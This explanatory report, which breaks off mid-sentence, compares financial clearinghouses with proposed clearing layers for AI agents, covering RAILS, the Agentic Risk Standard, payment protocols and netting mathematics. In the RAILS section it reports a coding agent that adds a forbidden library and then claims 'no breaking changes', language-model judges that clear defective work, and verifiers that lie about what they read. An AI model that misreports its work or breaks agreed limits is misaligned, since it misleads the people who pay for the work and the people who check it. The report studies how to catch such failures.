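# Risks of routing many AI agents' coordination through one central clearing layer

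## What clearing is, and what it would mean for AI agents

Clearing is the work between agreeing a trade and finishing it. It involves recording what each side owes, offsetting debts that run in opposite directions and making sure the final payment arrives. Two firms can do this between themselves, but when many firms trade with one another, they often give the job to a central body called a clearinghouse. In *Trust at Machine Speed*, Chiu traces the idea to London in the 1770s, when bank clerks stopped walking to every rival bank each day and began meeting in a tavern on Lombard Street to exchange cheques.

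Chiu's essay argues that AI agents now need something similar. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, contracting or running code, on behalf of a person or organisation, known as its principal. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to trade with one another faster and in greater numbers than people can directly oversee. In one of their examples, a robot pays a second robot to do a job nearby, and the second robot pays an online agent for information that helps it decide whether the price is fair. Perhaps no person would be watching either payment.

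In this report, a clearing layer is a shared service through which many agents' obligations pass. It might record the obligations, judge whether the agents met them, net them, guarantee them or settle them. The organisation that runs it is the operator. Nobody has decades of experience with a clearing layer for AI agents, but finance has long sent a market's obligations through one body, and researchers have studied that practice closely. We therefore start with what a clearinghouse does to a trade.

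### One trade through a clearinghouse

*Central counterparties*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Rehlon and Nixon, describes a construction company that borrows for three years at a floating interest rate. Its rental income is fixed, so it wants fixed interest costs too. It asks its bank for an interest rate swap, a contract under which the company pays a fixed rate and receives a floating one. The bank then finds a dealer to take the other side. At this point the bank and the dealer have an ordinary contract with each other, and if the dealer goes bust, the bank bears the loss.

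Novation changes that by replacing the one contract with two on mirrored terms, one between the bank and the clearinghouse (which regulators call a central counterparty, or CCP) and one between the clearinghouse and the dealer. Movements in interest rates cost the clearinghouse nothing, because it collects on one contract whatever it owes on the other, but it takes on the risk that one side stops paying.

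Pirrong (2009), in *The Economics of Clearing in Derivatives Markets*, writes that default risks "do not disappear" with clearing. The paper compares a clearinghouse to a mutual insurance company, whose members share the risks. A clearinghouse's members are the firms that deal with it directly, mostly large banks and brokers. A member can lose money when another fails, even if the two never traded. The construction company is not a member, so it has to go through its bank, which must pay what the company owes if it defaults.

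The clearinghouse relies on collateral, called margin, before it calls on the members. Both sides post initial margin at the outset to cover losses the clearinghouse might suffer while replacing a failed member's contracts. Contracts with volatile prices, or ones that would take a long time to sell, need more of it. Variation margin covers losses that have already happened. At least once a day, the side whose contract has lost value pays the difference, and the side that gained receives it, so large debts cannot build up unnoticed. Suppose the dealer fails in the second year. The clearinghouse might auction the dealer's half of the swap to another member and use the dealer's margin to cover the cost, while the bank's contract continues. If the margin runs out, other funds absorb the remaining losses in a fixed order.

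Rehlon and Nixon illustrate netting with three banks, where A owes C £8 million, C owes B £10 million and B owes A £6 million. Bilateral netting, the offsetting of debts within a pair, would achieve nothing because no two banks owe each other. Without a clearinghouse, they would pay a total of £24 million. Once novation has made the clearinghouse everyone's counterparty, it can add up each bank's position, so that A pays in £2 million, C pays in £2 million and B takes out £4 million. This is multilateral netting. B's exposure, meaning what B would lose if the other side failed now and B held no collateral, falls from £10 million to £4 million, and is now to the clearinghouse instead of C. The last step is settlement, when those three sums are paid.

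### The reform after 2008

Lehman Brothers was party to more than 900,000 derivatives contracts when it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008 (Fleming and Sarkar, *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*). The insurer AIG nearly went bankrupt a day later. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a debt goes bad, on securities backed by real estate. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts the government help eventually available to AIG at $182.3 billion, and cites testimony by Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke that AIG owed or might owe banks $50 billion through loans, credit lines and derivatives. Outsiders could not see who stood to lose what, and the collateral behind many of these private contracts may have been too thin. Rehlon and Nixon say this worsened the wider drying-up of markets.

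Fleming and Sarkar found that after Lehman failed, counterparties to its centrally cleared trades mostly got their money back, while many of those with uncleared derivatives lost heavily. The London clearinghouse LCH.Clearnet closed out a Lehman portfolio of 66,000 interest rate trades, with a face value of $9 trillion, in three weeks and without using up the margin it held. The process was messier at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which pushed through a bulk sale of Lehman's own positions that cost Lehman more than $1.2 billion, plus a further $100 million beyond its margin requirement.

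In September 2009, G20 leaders meeting in Pittsburgh agreed that all standardised derivatives traded privately between firms should go through clearinghouses. *Derivatives Markets and Central Counterparties*, published by the FSB, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, lists the accompanying commitments: firms would report every such contract to a central database, and uncleared contracts would face higher capital requirements and minimum margin. By February 2013, clearinghouses handled 41% of outstanding interest rate swaps and 12% of credit derivatives. At the end of 2025, they handled 78.8% of interest rate derivatives and 70.2% of credit default swaps, according to *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) by ISDA, the industry's trade association. These 2025 figures may count some trades twice, because novation turns one trade into two;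 ISDA's minimum estimates, which allow for this, are 64.9% and 54.0%.

It is easy to overstate what clearing could have done in 2008. Pirrong points out that Lehman defaulted on its derivatives because it had lost money on other things, chiefly mortgage securities. Clearing did protect the firms on the other side of Lehman's cleared trades. AIG's swaps cost it more than $30 billion, but McDonald and Paulson show that it also lost at least $21 billion by lending out its insurance companies' bonds and investing the cash it received in mortgage-related assets. A clearinghouse for swaps would not have prevented that second loss.

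### Five jobs a central layer could do

A clearinghouse combines several tasks, and a service for AI agents need not perform all of them. The main international standards for this infrastructure, CPSS and IOSCO's *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), already treat payment systems, securities settlement systems, central counterparties and trade repositories as different kinds of institution. For agents, five tasks are worth distinguishing.

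A clearing layer could introduce agents to one another, which means establishing whom each agent acts for and whether that principal has the authority and money it claims.

A clearing layer for AI agents could judge whether work was done. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) calls this job "clearing", which departs from financial usage because financial clearing doesn't assess whether a swap was well made. The paper argues that neither authorisation nor payment establishes whether the work was done. For example, an agent authorised to book a flight may still choose the wrong airport.

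A central clearing layer could net what agents owe each other, as in the three-bank example. It could also guarantee performance by compensating one side when the other fails, and it could move the money.

Guaranteeing differs from the other four jobs because the operator promises to cover other parties' debts. An operator that only introduces, judges, nets or pays may face claims if it does its job badly, but it has made no such promise. A guarantor needs margin, reserves and a rule for sharing losses, and a large enough failure among its members can bankrupt it. Only a layer that guarantees performance fully resembles a clearinghouse, and much of the financial research on margin and shared losses applies only to that kind. Even in finance, the name covers more than one arrangement. Bernanke (2011) said in a conference speech, *Clearinghouses, Financial Stability, and Financial Reform*,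 that clearinghouses guarantee trades "in many cases", which implies that they don't always do so. The proposals for agents also differ in which of the five jobs the layer would do.

### A chain of three purchases

Suppose a manufacturer's procurement agent needs a supply contract written. It hires a drafting agent, run by a legal services firm, for $100. The drafting agent buys data on standard contract terms from a third agent, run by a data firm, for $60. To assemble the data, the third agent rents computing time on the manufacturer's spare servers for $40.

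Without a central layer there are three separate agreements and $200 of payments. Each firm sees only its own dealings, and the manufacturer has no idea that its computing customer is helping to produce its own contract. If the manufacturer fails to pay its $100, the legal firm may not be able to pay the data firm, which may then be unable to pay the manufacturer. A layer that nets the payments would see the whole loop:

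| Firm | Owes | Is owed | Balance if all the work is accepted | Balance if the draft is rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $100 for the draft | $40 for computing | pays $60 | receives $40 |
| Legal firm | $60 for data | $100 for the draft | receives $40 | pays $60 |
| Data firm | $40 for computing | $60 for data | receives $20 | receives $20 |

Once all the work is accepted, the clearing layer collects $60 and pays out $60, replacing $200 of separate payments. If the layer also guarantees performance, the legal firm's exposure falls from $100 to $40, and the firm now depends on the operator instead of the manufacturer.

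The saving depends on the layer having a record that the procurement agent and the server business belong to the same owner. A ledger that tracked agents but not their principals would treat them as separate parties, collecting the full $100 from one account and paying $40 into another. The debts in the table belong to firms because an agent is not a legal person, as Chiu notes in asking what a contract between two agents is.

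The last column shows the other problem, assuming that a rejected draft earns no fee but the legal firm still owes for the data it bought. Rejecting one draft then changes two firms' balances by $100 each. If the layer has already paid out as though the draft were accepted, it has to get $100 back from the legal firm. A layer that nets and settles therefore depends on someone having already judged the work correctly. The three banks didn't have this problem because nobody disputed the £8 million.

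### When the thing owed is work

The comparison with finance turns on three words that are simple for money and awkward for work.

An obligation under a swap is a sum that anyone can calculate from the contract and a published interest rate. In the chain above, each purchase creates a duty to do some work and a duty to pay if the work is acceptable. Only the payments can be netted, because computing time owed by one agent can't offset half a contract owed by another. The parties also need to define "acceptable" before the work starts. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose that they sign a record containing the task, the actions required and forbidden, the acceptance criteria and the evidence that will count. That is sensible, but it is a lot to specify for a $100 legal draft.

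"Exposure" is harder to apply to AI agents. If a dealer fails, its counterparty loses roughly what it costs to buy the same swap elsewhere at today's price. If the drafting agent never delivers, the manufacturer similarly loses the price of another draft and some time. But a bad draft that goes unnoticed can cost far more than a replacement. In one case in *RAILS*, a legal agent drafts a supply contract, and someone signs it before anybody notices the indemnity it gives away. Suppose this later costs the manufacturer $50,000. The ledger would have shown a $100 obligation throughout, and netting would not have reduced the $50,000 loss. Variation margin would not have helped either, because a half-written contract has no daily market price to base it on.

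The meaning of "default" changes most when clearing is applied to AI agents. On the day Lehman filed, eight clearinghouses declared it in default or suspended it. There was some confusion about which of its subsidiaries were still solvent, but everyone knew what kind of fact they had to establish. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan stress that a failure of performance differs from a failure of the counterparty, since a solvent and honest firm can deliver bad work. In Chiu's example, two agents agree on 500 units of a laboratory chemical at $12 each, but one of them has matched the order to a catalogue entry of slightly different purity. Both logs show agreement at every step, so somebody has to decide whether anyone failed, and who. An agent can also order the wrong thing and receive exactly what it ordered. Its principal is worse off, but a guarantee against default pays nothing because nobody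 has defaulted.

Finance has a milder version of this problem. Koeppl and Monnet (2010), in *The Emergence and Future of Central Counterparties*, argue that a clearinghouse cannot fully guarantee contracts tailored to the two parties, though it can usefully offer partial insurance. A standard swap can pass to another dealer unchanged, but a replacement drafting agent would probably have to start again. For bespoke work, a clearing layer may realistically be able to promise no more than a refund or a capped payment. The comparison with a clearinghouse holds up fairly well when agents buy computing time, which is close to a commodity, with a going price and other sellers.

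A clearing layer can remove risk, move it or concentrate it, and clearinghouses do some of each. Netting removes unnecessary payments, along with the chance that one of them fails. It also moves losses. Pirrong shows that when a firm goes bankrupt, netting lets its trading partners offset what it owes them against what they owe it. This leaves less for the firm's other creditors and doesn't change the total loss. Armenti and Crépey (2017), in *Central Clearing Valuation Adjustment*, list creating institutions that are too big to fail among the drawbacks of central clearing, and Bernanke warned in 2011 that centralising concentrates financial and operational risk in a few organisations. In the example, a layer that did all five jobs would spare the three firms $140 of payments, but all three would rely on one operator to have read the draft properly.

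## Proposed clearing layers for AI agents

By late 2026, agents had working ways to call tools, find one another, show they were authorised, and make payments. The other jobs of a clearing layer are much less developed. Two detailed proposals, RAILS and the Agentic Risk Standard, cover judging agents' work and compensating people when it goes wrong, but the evidence for both comes from synthetic tests.

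### The protocols in use

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan sort the existing protocols by what each one does. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from 2024, gives agents a standard way to call outside software and databases. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), from 2025, lets agents from different suppliers find out what the others can do and pass tasks between them, but like MCP, it does not move money.

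Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles a buyer's permission for an agent to make purchases. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes two modes. A buyer who is present approves a particular basket of goods, while a buyer who is away signs a broader mandate in advance, and the agent has to stay within its limits. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent serves a similar purpose, using a chain of signed credentials that shows the order to the merchant and the payment to the card network. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a merchant's website confirm that a visiting agent is authorised. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an IMF note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), describes the two card companies' agent shopping schemes as pilots.

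Payment is the part of agent clearing with substantial volume. Coinbase introduced x402, named after the web status code 402 "Payment Required", in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a server, the server replies with that code and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The server then checks and settles the payment, directly or through an intermediary, and delivers what the agent requested. Payment is usually in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

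On Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, x402 had handled about 1,500 payments by the middle of 2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. These figures come from the analytics company Chainalysis, as reported in *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes. But more than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents, so those roughly 120 million payments total about $12 million at most.

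It is also unclear how many of these payments are between agents. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running count on a monitoring site, shows about 414,000 agent-to-agent jobs on Base and a total of about $1.0 million settled between agents. It traces 87% of agent payments to 446 addresses and can match fewer than 1.5% of paying addresses to a named agent. Much of the x402 traffic may therefore come from a few busy programs buying data from ordinary online services. On these numbers, a clearinghouse for agents would currently handle very little money.

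### RAILS, a design for judging the work

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan of Evolutionairy AI, a Toronto company, proposed RAILS in June 2026. The company also produces the reliability scores RAILS would use. Their example is a $1,500 job in which a firm called Acme hires a coding agent to stop its payment software from charging some customers twice.

Both sides first sign the obligation. Acme's version lists the files the agent may change and forbids it from adding outside software libraries without approval. The agent's side puts up $500 in collateral. The two sides also agree on a minimum grade of evidence, called the admissibility floor, below which no money may move.

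RAILS has six grades of evidence. The lowest is the agent's own word. A cryptographically signed statement from the agent ranks slightly higher, since the agent can't later deny making it. A third-party witness's signature and a receipt from a disinterested outside system both rank above that, and neither outranks the other. A record from tamper-resistant hardware ranks higher still, and a mathematical proof that the computation was correct ranks highest. Acme will release the fee only on hardware-grade evidence or better.

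Once the agent has submitted its evidence, a panel of verifiers examines it. The panel can mix automated checks, language models and people. Each verifier gives a verdict and declares which evidence it relied on, and its vote then carries this weight:

*weight = the verifier's reliability score, if everything it relied on meets the floor; otherwise 0*

In the example, the agent fixes the double charging but adds a forbidden library, then reports "Issue resolved, no breaking changes." A language model on the panel passes the work based on that report. Its vote doesn't count because its response discloses that it relied on the agent's word. An Acme engineer misses the library and also passes the work, but an automated check of the library rule catches the violation.

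The clearing decision records that the repair worked, that the agent broke a rule and that removing the library will cost about $200. Under a settlement instruction, an escrow service then pays $1,300 of the fee, withholds $200 and holds the collateral during a 24-hour appeal window. The decision becomes final once the window has closed, provided the evidence meets the minimum standard, the panel's confidence is high enough and no dispute is still open. Until then, whoever moves the money must be able to reverse the payment.

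The example supports the evidence floor less than it first appears to. The floor removed one bad vote, but the library check found the fault and would have found it even with that vote counted. It is also unclear why the library check prevailed, since the default method is a weighted majority and four of the five remaining verifiers passed the work. Presumably a conflict rule in the contract lets one clear breach override the other votes. An operator would have to write such rules for every kind of job, and the results would depend heavily on getting them right.

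RAILS requires stronger safeguards for jobs with higher stakes. A small, routine job gets one automated check, immediate settlement and no collateral, while the riskiest jobs need a full panel, a human arbiter and full collateral.

### Testing the evidence floor

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan tested the floor on 180 synthetic cases drawn from 48 scenarios. In each case, an agent claims to have finished a job, and a language model decides whether to release payment. Nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral acted as judges, first alone and then inside RAILS. The cases included 30 matched twins, in which an honest report and a defective one described the same task and fix in the same words. The two differed only in a label the judges couldn't see.

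No judge cleared the honest twins more often than the defective ones, which was more or less inevitable because the text gave them no way to tell the two apart. The judges differed in how readily they cleared work. Four of them (three Claude models and GPT-5.5) never cleared defective work backed only by the agent's word, but they cleared only 41.7% to 50% of legitimate work. Every judge that cleared more than 70% of legitimate work also cleared at least 43.3% of such defective work. Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared 43.3% of it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested in the same week, cleared 96.7%.

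Inside RAILS, none of the nine judges cleared any of the defective work, because these cases relied on the agent's word and the floor discards any verdict based on that. It discards the honest cases for the same reason. When the evidence was thin, a fixed floor at the hardware grade let nothing through.

The remedy is to lower the floor for small jobs. In a separate simulation, jobs ranged from $1 to $100,000, with as many between $1 and $10 as between $10,000 and $100,000. A floor that rose with the stakes let 40.7% of jobs through, while 99.9% of the money still required hardware-grade evidence or better. Both figures fit a cut-off of about $100, because two-fifths of jobs spread this way are worth less than that and together they hold only about a thousandth of the money. The $100 legal draft from the earlier example would fall at the cut-off, but RAILS raises the requirements for legal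 work and for actions that are hard to undo, so an operator might treat the draft as riskier than its price suggests.

In one other group of cases, the evidence was a hardware-grade log that named the failed tests, and every model caught every defect without RAILS. In another, the only sign of trouble was an informal, unsigned note. Claude Opus 4.8 used the note to flag all but one of the bad jobs, while GPT-5.5 let half of them through. RAILS had to ignore the note and refuse to settle. The floor therefore protects a buyer against a judge that accepts an agent's unsupported claims, but it also discards weak evidence that happens to be true.

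The results are encouraging for software, where test logs are plentiful. They are less informative about the legal draft, because a hardware record can prove which draft the agent delivered but not whether an indemnity clause is a bad idea. Somebody still has to read the contract, and a verifier can reach the wrong conclusion even when the evidence is faultless.

De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan also ran about 1.23 million simulated attacks, and none produced a payment instruction that rested on evidence below the floor. They call these "conformance results rather than discoveries", which is fair, because the software was doing what its specification required. The figures on collusion are more informative. A verifier that lies about what it has read can't be detected from a single case, only through repeated audits. The median time to detection was about 547 audit rounds when 2% of cases were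 audited, and about 46 when 40% were.

### What RAILS leaves to others

The formal guarantee is only that no significant payment goes ahead on evidence below the agreed floor, assuming that verifiers honestly declare what they read and that the grades are correct. It doesn't cover availability, so a layer that delivered every correct decision a month late would still satisfy it. It also doesn't cover censorship, so an operator could quietly drop an awkward verifier from the panel without breaking it. Unavailability and censorship would be among the most serious failures for a layer that thousands of firms depended on.

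RAILS also lacks some functions of a financial clearinghouse. It sets the collateral and decides when an agent's side forfeits it, but other institutions hold the money. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave those institutions to decide how large a default fund should be, who pays into it and in what order it absorbs losses. They don't claim to have proved that the collateral would be enough. They say only the reliability score and the clearing decision are in service. Collateral and penalties are specified, but testing them at scale is future work.

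The paper describes the clearing function as neutral, but Evolutionairy AI would have influence over it. The company's own score would be the verifier that checks every job, and its published ratings of AI models would help determine how much weight other verifiers carry. Neutrality remains largely an aim because De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan leave open who would admit verifiers and who would hear complaints about an agent's record.

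### The Agentic Risk Standard, a design for compensation

Hua and colleagues instead assume that agents will sometimes fail whatever their developers do, and ask who should pay. Their Agentic Risk Standard, from April 2026, sets out when money moves, when someone can claim and what they get back. The team includes researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University and Google DeepMind, and people from t54 and Virtuals, two AI agent companies.

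The standard separates the fee for a job from any money the agent needs to do it. If an agent is making a slide deck, for example, the fee goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until an evaluator accepts the work. If the evaluator rejects the work, the buyer gets the fee back.

Jobs that put the buyer's own money in the agent's hands need more than this, because the loss can happen before anyone checks the result. In the paper's example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. An underwriter assesses the risk and offers cover for 20 cents if the agent's side posts $1 in collateral. If both accept, the $10 is released, and the agent exchanges it and submits the bank's receipt. If the evaluator finds a failure that the policy covers, the agent's side can lose its collateral and the underwriter pays Andy's loss up to an agreed limit. If the agent's side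 refuses to post collateral, Andy can still go ahead, but without cover.

Underwriting on these terms requires good estimates. If a failure wipes out the whole $10, the underwriter loses $9 after taking the collateral. A 20-cent premium then covers its losses only if fewer than about one job in 45 fails.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs. The typical job involved about $55, with a few much larger ones, and the average chance of failure was 15%. The underwriter set its terms with two formulas:

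*collateral = σ × M*

*premium = p × (1 − σ) × M × (1 + λ)*

Here M is the money at risk, p is the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, σ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that rises with p, and λ is the underwriter's mark-up. For a $100 job with a 10% chance of failure, σ at 0.4 and a 20% mark-up, the agent's side would post $40 and the buyer would pay $7.20. Buyers took out cover when it looked cheaper than their own rough estimate of the expected loss. The agent's side refused more often when the underwriter demanded more collateral.

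With perfect risk estimates and no mark-up, buyers took cover in 44.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%. The underwriter finished with a deficit of 1,412. With a 100% mark-up, buyers took cover in 12.6% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. The underwriter did best with a 60% mark-up, finishing with 9,431. Hua and colleagues conclude that a fair premium, with no mark-up, can't sustain an underwriter. This is true of any insurer with costs to cover, but the small deficit is weak evidence for it. The formulas make the underwriter break even on average when there is no mark-up, so a deficit in one run could easily be bad luck.

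One simulated underwriter failed to recognise any of the risky jobs. Its cover was cheap, take-up was 82%, and buyers' losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the simulation, but the underwriter lost 67,483. In the model, covered buyers get their money back however deep in debt the underwriter is, which would not be true of real buyers. The standard lets underwriters lock reserves in a vault for paying claims but does not require it.

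Each simulated job also succeeds or fails independently of the others. Real agents often run on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims in an afternoon. Insurers have begun to estimate losses from such common-model failures. The simulation cannot produce these failures, so its results apply only to ordinary, scattered mistakes.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, compares the standard to derivatives clearinghouses, which stop one default from cascading. The comparison is loose, because an underwriter here insures one job at a time, and nothing requires different jobs to share an underwriter or underwriters to share a fund. This arrangement is closer to insurance and avoids putting every obligation on one balance sheet. The standard also wouldn't help much with the legal draft, which counts as a fee-only job.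 Escrow would return the manufacturer's $100 if the evaluator spotted the bad clause, but if nobody spotted it until later, the standard would not cover the $50,000 loss.

### Keeping agents away from settlement

Davidovic and Tourpe are more concerned with where in a payment system an agent should be allowed to make decisions. A language model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions, whereas a payment system has to follow fixed rules and produce results that a court will recognise. They divide agent payments into three layers:

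- **Intent and orchestration.** Agents interpret what the user wants, search, compare and negotiate. MCP and A2A belong here.
- **Control and authorisation.** Fixed rules check the agent's identity, mandate and spending limits, and screen for fraud and sanctions. This is AP2's main place.
- **Settlement.** Card networks, bank payment systems or blockchains carry out the approved instruction exactly as it stands.

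x402 is harder to place. The text of the note discusses it under the first layer, while the accompanying table puts it in the second and third. Davidovic and Tourpe offer the division as a principle for designers and don't claim that existing systems all follow it. Their reasoning is that unpredictable decisions are tolerable as long as something predictable stands between them and an irreversible payment. Bank of England staff have also proposed governing agents through payment systems.

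None of the three layers checks whether the agent did the work. The middle layer checks whether the agent had permission to pay, and then the payment is made. RAILS would add the missing check, but it requires payments to stay reversible until the appeal window closes, which fits badly with a settlement layer designed for finality. Escrow is the obvious solution, because it can hold the money until the decision is final. The parties would have to add it themselves because, as Hua and colleagues point out, x402 makes payments but cannot hold them.

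### Which system does which job

| System | Introduces agents | Judges work | Nets debts | Guarantees | Moves money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | No | No | No | No | No | In use, for tools |
| A2A | Partly: shows what agents can do | No | No | No | No | In use, for communication |
| AP2 | Partly: proves permission | No | No | No | No | Published standard |
| Visa and Mastercard agent schemes | Partly: prove identity and permission | No | No | No | Through existing card networks | Pilots in April 2026 |
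| x402 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Live, more than 138 million payments |
| RAILS | Partly: keeps reliability records | Yes | No | No, but sets collateral | No, but issues instructions | Scores and decisions in service; the rest specified |
| Agentic Risk Standard | No | Relies on an outside evaluator | No | Yes, if an underwriter agrees | Holds fees; another system moves them | Open-source design, tested in simulation |

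The netting column is empty because these systems handle obligations one at a time. The manufacturer, the legal firm and the data firm would still make $200 of payments to settle balances of $60. The two proposals could otherwise work together, with RAILS deciding whether a job failed and the Agentic Risk Standard providing the money to act on that decision. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan make the same point and cite the standard as a potential user of RAILS.

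Supporters of a shared layer argue that agents have nowhere to take a dispute. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan describe a logistics agent that may book freight up to a fixed price. It passes the job to a broker's agent, which passes it to a carrier's agent, which reserves a port slot above the limit. The port has done what it agreed to do and the payment has gone through, so a card company has nothing to reverse. Under RAILS, the agents would sign a new obligation at each handover, and the chain of records would show where the limit was lost, whereas separate records at three firms might never be compared.

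A shared layer could also give agents better track records than the existing ratings, which are poor. According to ASPERN, ten addresses wrote 38% of the roughly 818,000 ratings it has read, and 89% of rated agents have only one rater. An operator that saw completed jobs could base its records on those instead. Hua and colleagues add that people who can't limit their losses will give agents only low-stakes work, so guarantees would allow agents to do more. Gong (2026) similarly argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that agents make it cheaper to find suppliers and agree terms but add the cost of checking what the agents did, so they are worth using only if shared infrastructure lowers the combined cost. Gong would therefore treat agent payments as financial market infrastructure, the category that includes clearinghouses.

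Much of this argument supports common rules, which don't require a common operator. Email works this way, with many providers following the same standards. According to PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026), rival AI companies are already writing shared protocols for agents. Several competing firms could run RAILS, and any number of underwriters could follow the Agentic Risk Standard. The case for a common operator is stronger for netting, because an operator can only offset debts it knows about.

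The case for clearing also fits poorly with what agents currently buy. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept that a $5 job can't cover the cost of a panel of six verifiers, and that clearing adds little when the buyer can cheaply test the result. Most x402 payments are for less than 10 cents, and many are for things like data or a software check, where a bad result costs little to replace. Larger jobs that are harder to check would justify a clearing layer, but so far there is little sign of agents doing many of them for one another.

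## Netting and when a central layer reduces what is at risk

In the loop of three purchases, netting would spare the firms $140 of payments. But a central layer that nets only some of the debts between firms can leave them with more at risk than before. Economists studying derivatives have worked out fairly precisely when that happens.

### Two ways of offsetting debts

Dealers who trade regularly with each other already net bilaterally across all outstanding trades between them, from interest rate swaps to currency contracts. This removes a great deal of risk without a central body. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) cites June 2008 figures in which bilateral netting reduced exposures from $20.4 trillion to $3.9 trillion, although the lower figure excludes credit default swaps.

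Bilateral netting can't reduce debts that run in a circle, like those among the three banks in the earlier example. If the three debts are equal, say $100 million each on credit default swaps, a clearinghouse cancels them all.

Suppose dealer A would lose $100 million on credit default swaps if dealer B failed, while B would lose $150 million on interest rate swaps if A failed. Netting the two leaves B with an exposure of $50 million to A. If a clearinghouse takes over only the credit default swaps, B owes its $100 million to the clearinghouse and can no longer withhold it if A fails, so B's exposure to A rises to $150 million. A will probably have to post more collateral to B as well.

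### How many parties it takes

Duffie and Zhu calculated which effect is larger on average. They imagine N dealers who all trade with one another in K kinds of derivative. For each pair of dealers and each kind of derivative, the balance between them on a future day follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and is equally likely to favour either dealer. The kinds are equally risky and independent of one another.

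A dealer stands to lose only when the balance is in its favour. Its average exposure to one counterparty on one kind is therefore the average of the bell curve with every negative value counted as zero, which comes to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. When the two dealers net all K kinds, some balances cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of σ√K instead of σK. A dealer has N − 1 counterparties, so its average exposure under bilateral netting is

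*0.4σ × (N − 1) × √K*

Then a clearinghouse takes over one kind. The dealer still nets the other K − 1 kinds with each counterparty. On the cleared kind it has a single balance with the clearinghouse, which is the sum of N − 1 independent amounts and has a standard deviation of σ√(N − 1). Its average exposure becomes

*0.4σ × [(N − 1) × √(K − 1) + √(N − 1)]*

The second total is smaller than the first when √K − √(K − 1) is greater than 1/√(N − 1), which rearranges to

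*K < N² / (4(N − 1))*

For a large market, the right-hand side is roughly a quarter of N. If there are two kinds of derivative, clearing one of them lowers average exposure only with at least 7 dealers. If there are four kinds, at least 15 dealers are needed. A clearinghouse that took over every kind would not split dealers' positions, and it would lower average exposure in any market with more than two dealers.

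Real derivatives are not equally risky, so Duffie and Zhu also derived a version for unequal ones. With 8 dealers, clearing credit default swaps lowers average exposure only if a dealer's exposure on them is at least 88% of its exposure on everything else combined. With 26 dealers, the threshold is 41.7%. The exchange company ICE was then setting up an eight-dealer clearinghouse for credit default swaps, and Duffie and Zhu thought it would be hard to argue that these swaps reached even 41.7%.

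Clearing also concentrates exposure. With 10 dealers and 5 equally risky kinds of contract, a dealer's average exposure to the clearinghouse is 50% greater than its exposure to any single dealer. The calculation weights a dollar of exposure to the clearinghouse the same as a dollar of exposure to a dealer. This makes the condition too strict in one respect, because a clearinghouse is usually less likely to fail than a dealer, and too lenient in another, because its failure would do far more damage.

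### Unequal and correlated risks

*Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives* (Cont and Kokholm, 2012) applies the same framework with different assumptions, using market values for six classes of derivative in June 2010. If every class has the same risk per dollar, a clearinghouse for credit default swaps would need 461 members before average exposure fell, far more than any real one was likely to have. If credit default swaps are three times as risky per dollar as the other classes, 54 members would be enough. Adding a 10% correlation between the classes reduces that number to 17. If credit default swaps are instead twice as risky per dollar as the other classes and the correlation is 20%, the number is 11.

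Central clearing helps more when the cleared class is riskier, because that class makes up more of what dealers stand to lose and gives the clearinghouse more to net. Correlation between classes also helps. Bilateral netting depends on a balance in one class offsetting an opposite balance in another. If the balances tend to point the same way, they offset each other less, so splitting them between the clearinghouse and bilateral netting loses less netting.

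The factor of three is somewhat high. Cont and Kokholm estimated a ratio of only about 2.5, even though they used companies from a high-volatility index and daily price changes from July 2007 to July 2009, a period that includes the worst of the financial crisis. Putting 2.5 into the same formula gives about 76 members instead of 54. With either ratio, a modest change in the assumptions cuts the required membership by hundreds.

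They also simulated a market of 20 dealers, ten with the actual positions of the largest US dealers in March 2009 and ten invented European counterparts. Clearing 90% of interest rate swaps, by far the largest class, cut total average exposure to 74% of its uncleared level. Clearing only credit default swaps, at 85%, raised it to 102%, or lowered it to 99% if the classes were slightly correlated. Clearing both classes reduced it to 64% with separate clearinghouses and to 56% with a single one.

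These results conflict with Duffie and Zhu less than the argument between the papers suggests. Clearing credit default swaps first would have achieved almost nothing, but clearing the biggest class first works well, even with only 20 dealers, and makes the smaller class worth adding afterwards.

But clearing interest rate swaps left State Street, one of the smallest dealers in the sample, with 1% more exposure than before. Clearing also reduced average exposure much more than extreme exposure. JPMorgan's average exposure fell by 28%, but the level that its exposure would exceed only 1% of the time fell by just 5%. When a dealer replaces many small exposures with one large one, high exposure to one counterparty is less likely to be offset by low exposure to others.

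### Parties with few counterparties

Both papers assume that every dealer trades with every other. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, dropped this assumption and let each party have its own number of counterparties, S. The derivation is otherwise the same, with S in place of N − 1 and an average taken over all the parties. Clearing one kind lowers average exposure if

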